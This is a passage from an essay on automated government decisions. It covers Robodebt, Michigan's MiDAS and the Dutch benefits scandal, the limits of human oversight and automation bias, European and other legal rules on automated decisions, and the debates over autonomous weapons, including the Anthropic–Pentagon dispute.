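Australian officials made the same mistake by hand. Services Australia, the department's successor, lists a manual process among Robodebt's early versions. In 2015 the department's officers also relied on tax data to raise debts when people didn't reply. The law was sound on this point, so the fault lay in a policy that broke it. But at 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed more than 43 years to complete the 866,857 reviews. The department could have hired more officers, but their salaries would have used up much of the money it hoped to recover. Automation made the policy look affordable, and without it the department would probably have harmed far fewer people.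 The website worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff anyway.

In Michigan, staff were wrong in 44% of the cases they took part in. At that error rate, the cases MiDAS decided alone would have produced about 16,500 fewer false findings of fraud. This estimate is rough because nobody assigned cases at random, and staff may have received the clearer ones. Staff were also responding to the program's warnings, which may have caused some of their errors. The legislature chose the quadruple penalty, which would have been just as ruinous if a person had imposed it.

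Dutch officials would probably have done most of the same harm without the program. They applied the all-or-nothing rule themselves, and their fraud teams targeted whole childminding agencies without a risk score. Automation did make it easier to pay advances first and check later, which let large debts build up, and the risk scores directed attention towards people without Dutch citizenship. But removing the program would have left the rule in place. A hardship clause could have helped more families than a better algorithm. Bovens and Zouridis had recommended such clauses in 2002, but the benefits law that parliament passed in 2005 had no general one until 2020.

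Bad law, or a harsh reading of it, explains most of the Dutch harm, and an unlawful policy explains why Robodebt's debts were wrong. Automation most clearly added speed and scale. An official who applies a bad rule to one family a day, or her colleagues, may begin to have doubts after a month, but by then a program may have sent 80,000 letters. Officials might not have objected in time, and the Dutch ones mostly didn't, but a slower process gives families, lawyers and journalists longer to notice the problem.

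Automation can also reverse the burden of proof. When staff handle a case by hand, an unanswered letter leaves the file unfinished, and someone has to phone, ask the employer or give up. A program needs an instruction for what to do when no one replies. In Australia and Michigan, the designers programmed their systems to treat silence as confirmation of the debt or fraud. They could have had the systems close the case or pass it to an officer, but that would have saved less money. The Australian department also demanded evidence from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. This would have been unfair without computers too, but computers made it easy to demand such evidence from hundreds of thousands of people at once.

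Finally, people may have nobody to explain their case to. The Australian department deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Someone who had lost her job in December could have explained that in one sentence, but the online form asked her to confirm her annual earnings. If she truthfully did so, the system could use her answer to create the debt. A phone number wouldn't have been enough by itself, because the officers answering would also have needed the authority to change the result. The programmers weren't necessarily careless, since testing for bugs wouldn't reveal a problem in software that carried out a bad instruction exactly.

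Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such failures. The evidence from the three countries supports this. An audit can find a faulty formula, but it can't stop ministers from wanting savings or officials from hiding legal advice.

### Systems that nobody investigates

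These three cases show how automated decisions go wrong but not how often. Robodebt led to a royal commission because it failed. A program that had calculated student grants correctly for twenty years would be unlikely to get a public inquiry or much press coverage. Human errors are under-reported too, because scattered mistakes are harder to notice than a uniform one like the blood-type error in the lung score.

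We therefore need evidence from people who did not know whether the system had failed when they collected it. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software supported the whole decision. They found that most errors occurred when it supported only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. This supports fully automating clear rules. We can infer much less from it about waivers, where the rule itself requires judgement. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the Australian inquiry also accepted that automation can make decisions more consistent and accurate "when done well".

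Some programs find people who are owed money instead of detecting debts. In 2016 Portugal began matching tax and social security records with energy companies' customer lists so that poor households would get an energy discount without applying. The number of households receiving it rose from about 150,000 to more than 700,000. Most of the new recipients had evidently missed out before because they didn't know about the discount or hadn't managed to apply.

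The errors of a larger American system are better documented. In the second half of 2021, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) paid families part of the child tax credit each month and used tax returns to work out who qualified, so most families didn't have to apply. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported in 2022 that about 98% of the payments it examined were correct. The IRS had sent about $1.1 billion to 1.5 million taxpayers who shouldn't have received it and had failed to send $3.7 billion to 4.1 million eligible taxpayers.

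The 98% figure is encouraging, but it covers only payments the IRS made, so it leaves out the families who should have been paid and weren't. Some of the poorest families had never filed a tax return and were hard for the system to find. Child poverty fell from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021 on the Census Bureau's measure that counts such benefits, then rose to 12.4% in 2022 after the payments had ended. Those figures reflect the combined effect of the payments and other pandemic aid, but they don't show whether a machine was better than officials at deciding who should get the money. Officials could hardly have reviewed tens of millions of files in time, though.

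The credit's designers also planned for mistakes. The law let a low-income family keep up to $2,000 per child if it had been overpaid because a child had moved to another household. Under Robodebt, by contrast, recipients had to prove the government wrong. A missed payment can still hurt a family badly, but the family can claim it later and doesn't have to defend itself against an accusation.

This asymmetry is another reason to let the debt office's program grant waivers but leave refusals to officials. However, an overgenerous program spends public money that could have helped someone else. Because people complain less about mistakes in their favour, the agency would have to check a sample of the waivers it had granted as well as the appeals it received.

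### Language models in public decisions

Little evidence has yet been published on language models that settle people's benefits or debts. One of the better-documented government uses involved contracts. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a member of the Trump administration's cost-cutting team had used a language model to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The model labelled more than 2,000 of them "munchable". It received only about the first 2,500 words of each document, and it estimated that roughly 1,100 contracts were worth $34 million each, though some were worth only $35,000.

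The department said that staff reviewed the list before cancelling anything, so the model only recommended decisions. Better software could also fix the mistakes about money. The more revealing problem is that the model was instructed to spare work that directly supported patient care, without an explanation of what counted as direct support. Maintaining a hospital's lifts isn't treatment, for example, but patients may need those lifts to reach surgery.

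An experiment by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, also from 2025, suggests how a model might behave in a court or an appeals office. They gave GPT-4o an invented war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier study. They varied whether precedent favoured the defendant and whether the case file made him seem sympathetic, though sympathy should have been legally irrelevant. Sympathy influenced the judges more than precedent did. GPT-4o followed precedent and was hardly influenced by sympathy. The researchers had trouble getting it to decide as the judges did.

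That may help an unpopular defendant, much as the grants program helped girls who could sew. It is less reassuring when the law requires a decision about hardship, because the official then has to see why a particular family is different. But sympathy for a defendant isn't the same as attention to relevant facts, and a single invented case can't show whether the model would miss those facts too. Newer models may also decide differently.

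Language models also complicate Bovens and Zouridis's account of where discretion goes. With older software, a designer had to define "income" or "travel expenses" before the program would run, and a court or parliament could find that definition and reject it. An agency can now tell a language model to waive debts that cause "undue hardship" without defining the phrase. The resulting policy may be one that nobody chose, as with the models that compared kidney patients, and publishing the instructions would show the public only the words already in the law.

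## Human oversight and legal limits

Agencies that don't trust a program to settle waivers, but can't pay officials to work through every file, usually have the program propose a decision and an official approve it. This seems to combine the program's speed with human review, but it depends on officials catching the program's mistakes, and lawmakers have mostly assumed that they will.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that rely on people to oversee algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions that machines make alone, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green compared these policies with research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably do any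 of the things the policies expect of them.

### Automation bias

Much of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having evidence against it. The official makes an error of omission if she overlooks the child's hospital appointment because the program didn't flag it. She makes an error of commission if she reads about the appointment, sees that it matters, and still follows the program's advice to refuse. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people in a simulated cockpit made both kinds of error when they had a computer aid that was usually right. They did worse at monitoring than people who had no aid.

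Experienced staff also trust automated systems too much. Green cites a study of the London police, whose officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Training people and telling them to double-check can reduce this bias, but neither removes it.

People also overrule machines, often for the worse. In several parts of the United States, judges have rejected many recommendations to release defendants and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Gaudeul tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination by AI and found that they can fail by following a discriminatory recommendation or by distrusting a fair one.

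This evidence is mostly about predictions, and a judge who rejects a prediction may be weighing something the program ignores. Some overseers also do better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff see a risk score when they decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. When a fault made the tool display wrong scores, staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the tool put too much weight on a family's history.

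Reviewers should do roughly that, and the caseworkers could because they knew things about the family that the score left out. An official who has read the mother's letter can do the same, but one who sees only the program's summary has no other information to check it against.

### One change in a hundred

Poland tried the compromise on a large scale. From 2014, its job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the program used 24 facts about each person, such as age, disability and interview answers. A clerk asked each person what their main obstacle to finding work was, then had to match the answer to one of 22 options.

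The program put about a third of people in the group considered least likely to find work, according to the German research institute HIIG. In theory they could get some help, but most offices had little to offer them. Single mothers, disabled people and people in the countryside were more likely to be placed in this group.

The government had meant the program to advise clerks, who could refuse its result. Early statistics suggest that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. The program could have been right nearly every time, but clerks were evidently accepting results that many of their own offices did not find useful. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed.

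AlgorithmWatch gives two main reasons, which have little to do with automation bias. Clerks lacked time to consider each case, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Practice varied, and some offices treated the result as one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same program, similarly found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shape how well staff oversee a machine. Much of the research on oversight looks for psychological causes, but in Poland a good deal of the problem came from working conditions.

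If the Polish program had put 5% of people in the wrong group, clerks would have had to change at least 5% of results to fix every error. Had they changed a full 1%, and been right every time, four-fifths of the errors would have remained. The correction came instead from a legal challenge by Poland's Human Rights Commissioner. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the program could use. The government then decided to scrap the program by December 2019.

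### The person who takes the blame

A reviewer who can't prevent a system's mistakes can still be useful to an agency, because people can blame her for them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects a system and its designers by taking the blame for a failure she had little control over.

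One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take control. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane began to stall. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring aircraft flying on autopilot. The stall warning also misled them. It stopped when the plane tilted so steeply that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and it resumed whenever a pilot began to correct the problem. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

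American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, although the manufacturer already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes. The pilots did make a fatal mistake, but Elish argues that the system had made it likely by giving them little practice at flying and then requiring them to take over in an emergency. She accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

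She also applies the idea to an Uber test car that struck and killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

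Vasquez was partly at fault, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had given her the job of watching a car that almost never needed her, which people are known to do badly, and she was the only one a court punished. A moral crumple zone can therefore include someone who is partly at fault, as long as their share of the blame is much larger than their share of the control.

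Operators don't always get the blame when a machine fails. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known about the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became widely known. Elish expects operators to take the blame more often when an accident becomes news immediately.

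An official who signs sixty refusals a day is easy to blame because her name is on the letter, while the mother who receives it has never heard of the director who set the workload or the company that supplied the program. The agency could partly remedy this by recording what the screen displayed and how long the official had for each file. If a refusal was wrong, an inquiry could then see whether anyone in her place would have caught the error.

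### What real review needs

An official needs enough time to review a waiver properly. If reading the file takes an hour and she has eight minutes, it makes little difference how conscientious she is.

The reviewer also needs information about the family that doesn't come from the program, including the mother's letter and the bank statements. Many policies instead ask agencies to explain how the program reached its result, but Green cites experiments in which such explanations made people trust the program more, even when it was wrong. A more promising method is to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the program's recommendation.

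A person who reviews a machine's decision must have the authority to change it. Being able to add a note to the file, or to refer the case to a department that never replies, is not enough.

Finally, officials must not be worse off for disagreeing with the program. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override but nothing for accepting the program's result, so an official with a long queue will tend to accept it. An agency could ask for a one-sentence reason either way and stop judging officials by how often they agree with the program.

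An agency can check whether human review is working. Airports test their security staff by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary luggage, and a debt office could similarly add files with known errors to the queue its officials review. If the officials miss most of the errors, the agency shouldn't tell families that a person has checked their case.

Even a careful reviewer can increase the total number of errors. Suppose the program refuses 1,000 waivers and 50 of the refusals are wrong. The official reviewing them reverses 30 of those 50, but she also waives 40 debts that the program was right to collect. Her review raises the number of errors from 50 to 60, but it reduces the number of families with a wrong refusal from 50 to 20. If each debt is 3,000 euros, the 40 mistaken waivers cost the public 120,000 euros, or 4,000 for each of the 30 wrong refusals she corrected, which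 may well be worth paying to keep people in their homes.

The cost per family helped rises as the program becomes more accurate. If only 10 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong and the reviewer worked just as carefully, she would help 6 families and mistakenly waive about 42 debts, at a cost of roughly 21,000 euros per family. This is a problem for the compromise, because agencies justify adopting such programs by their accuracy, and a reviewer can add less as that accuracy improves.

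Green thinks policies on oversight also contradict themselves. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, when sentencing, as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the tool. Green objects that the tool is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does change one, it has the influence that worried the court. A coherent rule could let a score tip close cases without determining most sentences, but the court didn't defend Loomis's sentence that way.

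Green proposes that an agency should have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that its human reviewers improve the results, and get public approval before using it. This would move the main safeguard from the official to the people who choose the system. That seems right for errors that affect thousands of families at once. But Green judges reviewers mainly by whether they improve decisions, and the mother may also want someone to hear her out. If she has a moral right to a human decision, a statistical test of the reviewers can't show that the agency has respected it.

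### What "solely" means in European law

The law limits machine decisions in two ways that people often confuse. A ban on delegation forbids machines from making a certain decision, however good their record is, while a duty to supervise allows it as long as someone can watch and intervene.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, comes closest to a ban. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The right doesn't cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If the decision rests on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A government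 that wanted a program to decide waivers could pass a law allowing it, with suitable safeguards.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since an agency might escape the ban by having somebody click "approve". European regulators have said that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates people's credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend.

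This ruling concerns how much of a decision is delegated in practice rather than formally. If a score of 82 nearly always leads to a waiver and a score of 30 to a refusal, the score determines the outcome, no matter who signs the letter. By that reasoning, a scheme in which clerks changed 1 result in 100 would have been hard to describe as advisory. The ruling leaves courts to decide how much reliance on a score is too much, and an agency can still use one of the three exceptions.

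In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then claim that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. With this change, the article would look more like permission to automate decisions than it does now, and less like a right to have a person make them.

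A rule Germany adopted in 2017 fits the debt office much better. Under the country's general law on administrative procedure, a machine may issue an official decision by itself only if legislation permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A program could calculate a parking fee under this rule, but it couldn't decide what counts as undue hardship. The rule would apply even if the program made fewer mistakes than the officials.

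### Looser and tighter rules

Britain kept the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions after leaving the EU but loosened them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally let machines make significant decisions alone if they tell the people affected, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records. The family's case might fall under them because the child is ill, but a family whose only trouble was a lost job would have to rely on the general safeguards.

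For most decisions, this replaces a ban with a duty to provide review afterwards. Review protects people who know they can ask for it and have the energy to do so. Green points out that many don't, and that the decision may already have harmed them by the time anyone reviews it. For example, a family could lose its flat while waiting for a reply.

California moved the other way in September 2026, when it banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. The ban makes sense for dismissals, because a worker can lose her income overnight and usually has a manager who knows her. But the word "alone" raises the same difficulty as "solely". If a manager has to approve thirty dismissals in a morning, the ban will change very little, because she won't have time to consider each case properly.

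The EU's AI Act contains both bans and duties. Most of the bans, which have applied since February 2025, hold whether a person or a machine makes the final decision. For example, an authority may not use AI to score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in an unrelated part of life, even if an official approves each case. The ban on predicting crime is more limited. Police may not use AI to assess the risk that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits, but they may use it to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts.

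For other "high-risk" uses, the Act requires human supervision. These uses include programs that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so the debt office's program would probably count. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a program must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and reverse its output or stop it. The agency must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't expressly guarantee them enough time, though a court might treat time as a form of support.

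These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but according to The National Law Review, an amending law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, a family in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law. Once the duties apply, they will regulate how the agency uses the program but won't settle whether it should use one.

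### Dilemmas that nobody may standardise

In its 2017 report, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving supported automated cars if they caused less harm overall than human drivers. But a car might have to choose between one human life and another before any supervisor could review the decision. The commission held that genuine dilemmas like this depend on the actual situation and can't be clearly standardised, and that no one could program a car to resolve them in a way that was ethically beyond question.

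One reason is that courts judge such cases afterwards. A driver who swerves and kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may find that she wasn't to blame, given the shock and the few seconds she had. An engineer who writes the same choice into software has months to think and can't claim that excuse. This reasoning resembles Francis and Karhu's view that programming a machine differs morally from acting, but the commission used the difference to argue for restraint.

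A self-driving car must still do something when a crash is unavoidable. If it brakes in a straight line, its engineers have in effect decided who will be at risk. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving partly dealt with this by forbidding any choice based on personal features such as age or sex, and by accepting that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving includes the ban on weighing lives by personal features.

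The commission thus limited which factors a machine may use in a decision, rather than reserving the decision for a person. A car may brake for whoever is in front of it, but its software may not rank a child of eight above a man of eighty. Other agencies could adopt similar limits where human review is impossible. Such limits don't depend on an alert supervisor, and inspectors can check for them before the car goes on the road.

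### Weapons and the United Nations

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Their latest conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026.

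Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Supporters could move the negotiations to another forum, as happened with anti-personnel mines, but the countries most likely to build these weapons might then stay away.

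The International Committee of the Red Cross wants governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its proposal combines the two main objections to delegating moral decisions to machines. If better engineering made a weapon predictable, the first prohibition would no longer cover it. The prohibition on targeting people would remain, which makes sense if, as the dignity argument holds, a machine shouldn't decide to kill someone even when it identifies him correctly.

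American policy allows weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but a Pentagon directive, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so a commander could satisfy it by deciding where and when to release such a weapon, if reviewers considered that level of judgment appropriate.

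Nuclear weapons are the main exception to this reluctance to rule anything out. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. This was a political statement with no means of enforcement, but it shows that rival powers can agree to keep a particular decision from machines.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The United States has no general law against fully autonomous weapons, so a 2026 dispute about them began over contract terms. As The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* explains, Anthropic was negotiating a $200 million agreement for military use of its Claude models. It wanted to keep safeguards against using them in autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose.

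On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Officials had previously reserved this label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Anthropic sued in March, and Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month. In August she ruled for the company on four of its five claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, and called the designation "illegal and baseless".

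On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's separate decision, made under a different law, to exclude Claude from its supply chain, as PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports. This law doesn't require hostile intent. The majority accepted that commanders might reasonably worry that a maker's restrictions could stop its software from performing a lawful mission. It also found that the Pentagon excluded Claude because the company refused contract terms, not to punish it for speech. One judge dissented. The California ruling remained in force because it concerned the other designation.

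Both courts decided how the government may treat a supplier that won't help it let machines choose whom to kill, not whether machines may make that choice. Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons is narrower than the Red Cross's. According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), the company argues that AI models aren't reliable enough for such weapons. Because this is an objection to bad decisions, it would no longer apply to a sufficiently reliable model.

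The Pentagon replies that private companies shouldn't be able to constrain military action. It has a point, because voters can't remove a company's executives, and the limits in a contract may be dropped from the next one. But a company that refuses to supply something doesn't control the military, which can buy from someone else. Judge Lin said in March that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude". The dispute mainly shows how much a legislature leaves for suppliers and generals to decide when it doesn't settle the question itself.

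A law that banned fully autonomous weapons would still allow the usual compromise, in which a machine proposes targets and an officer approves them. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza had sometimes spent about twenty seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant. The Israeli army denied using a program to identify militants in this way and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.
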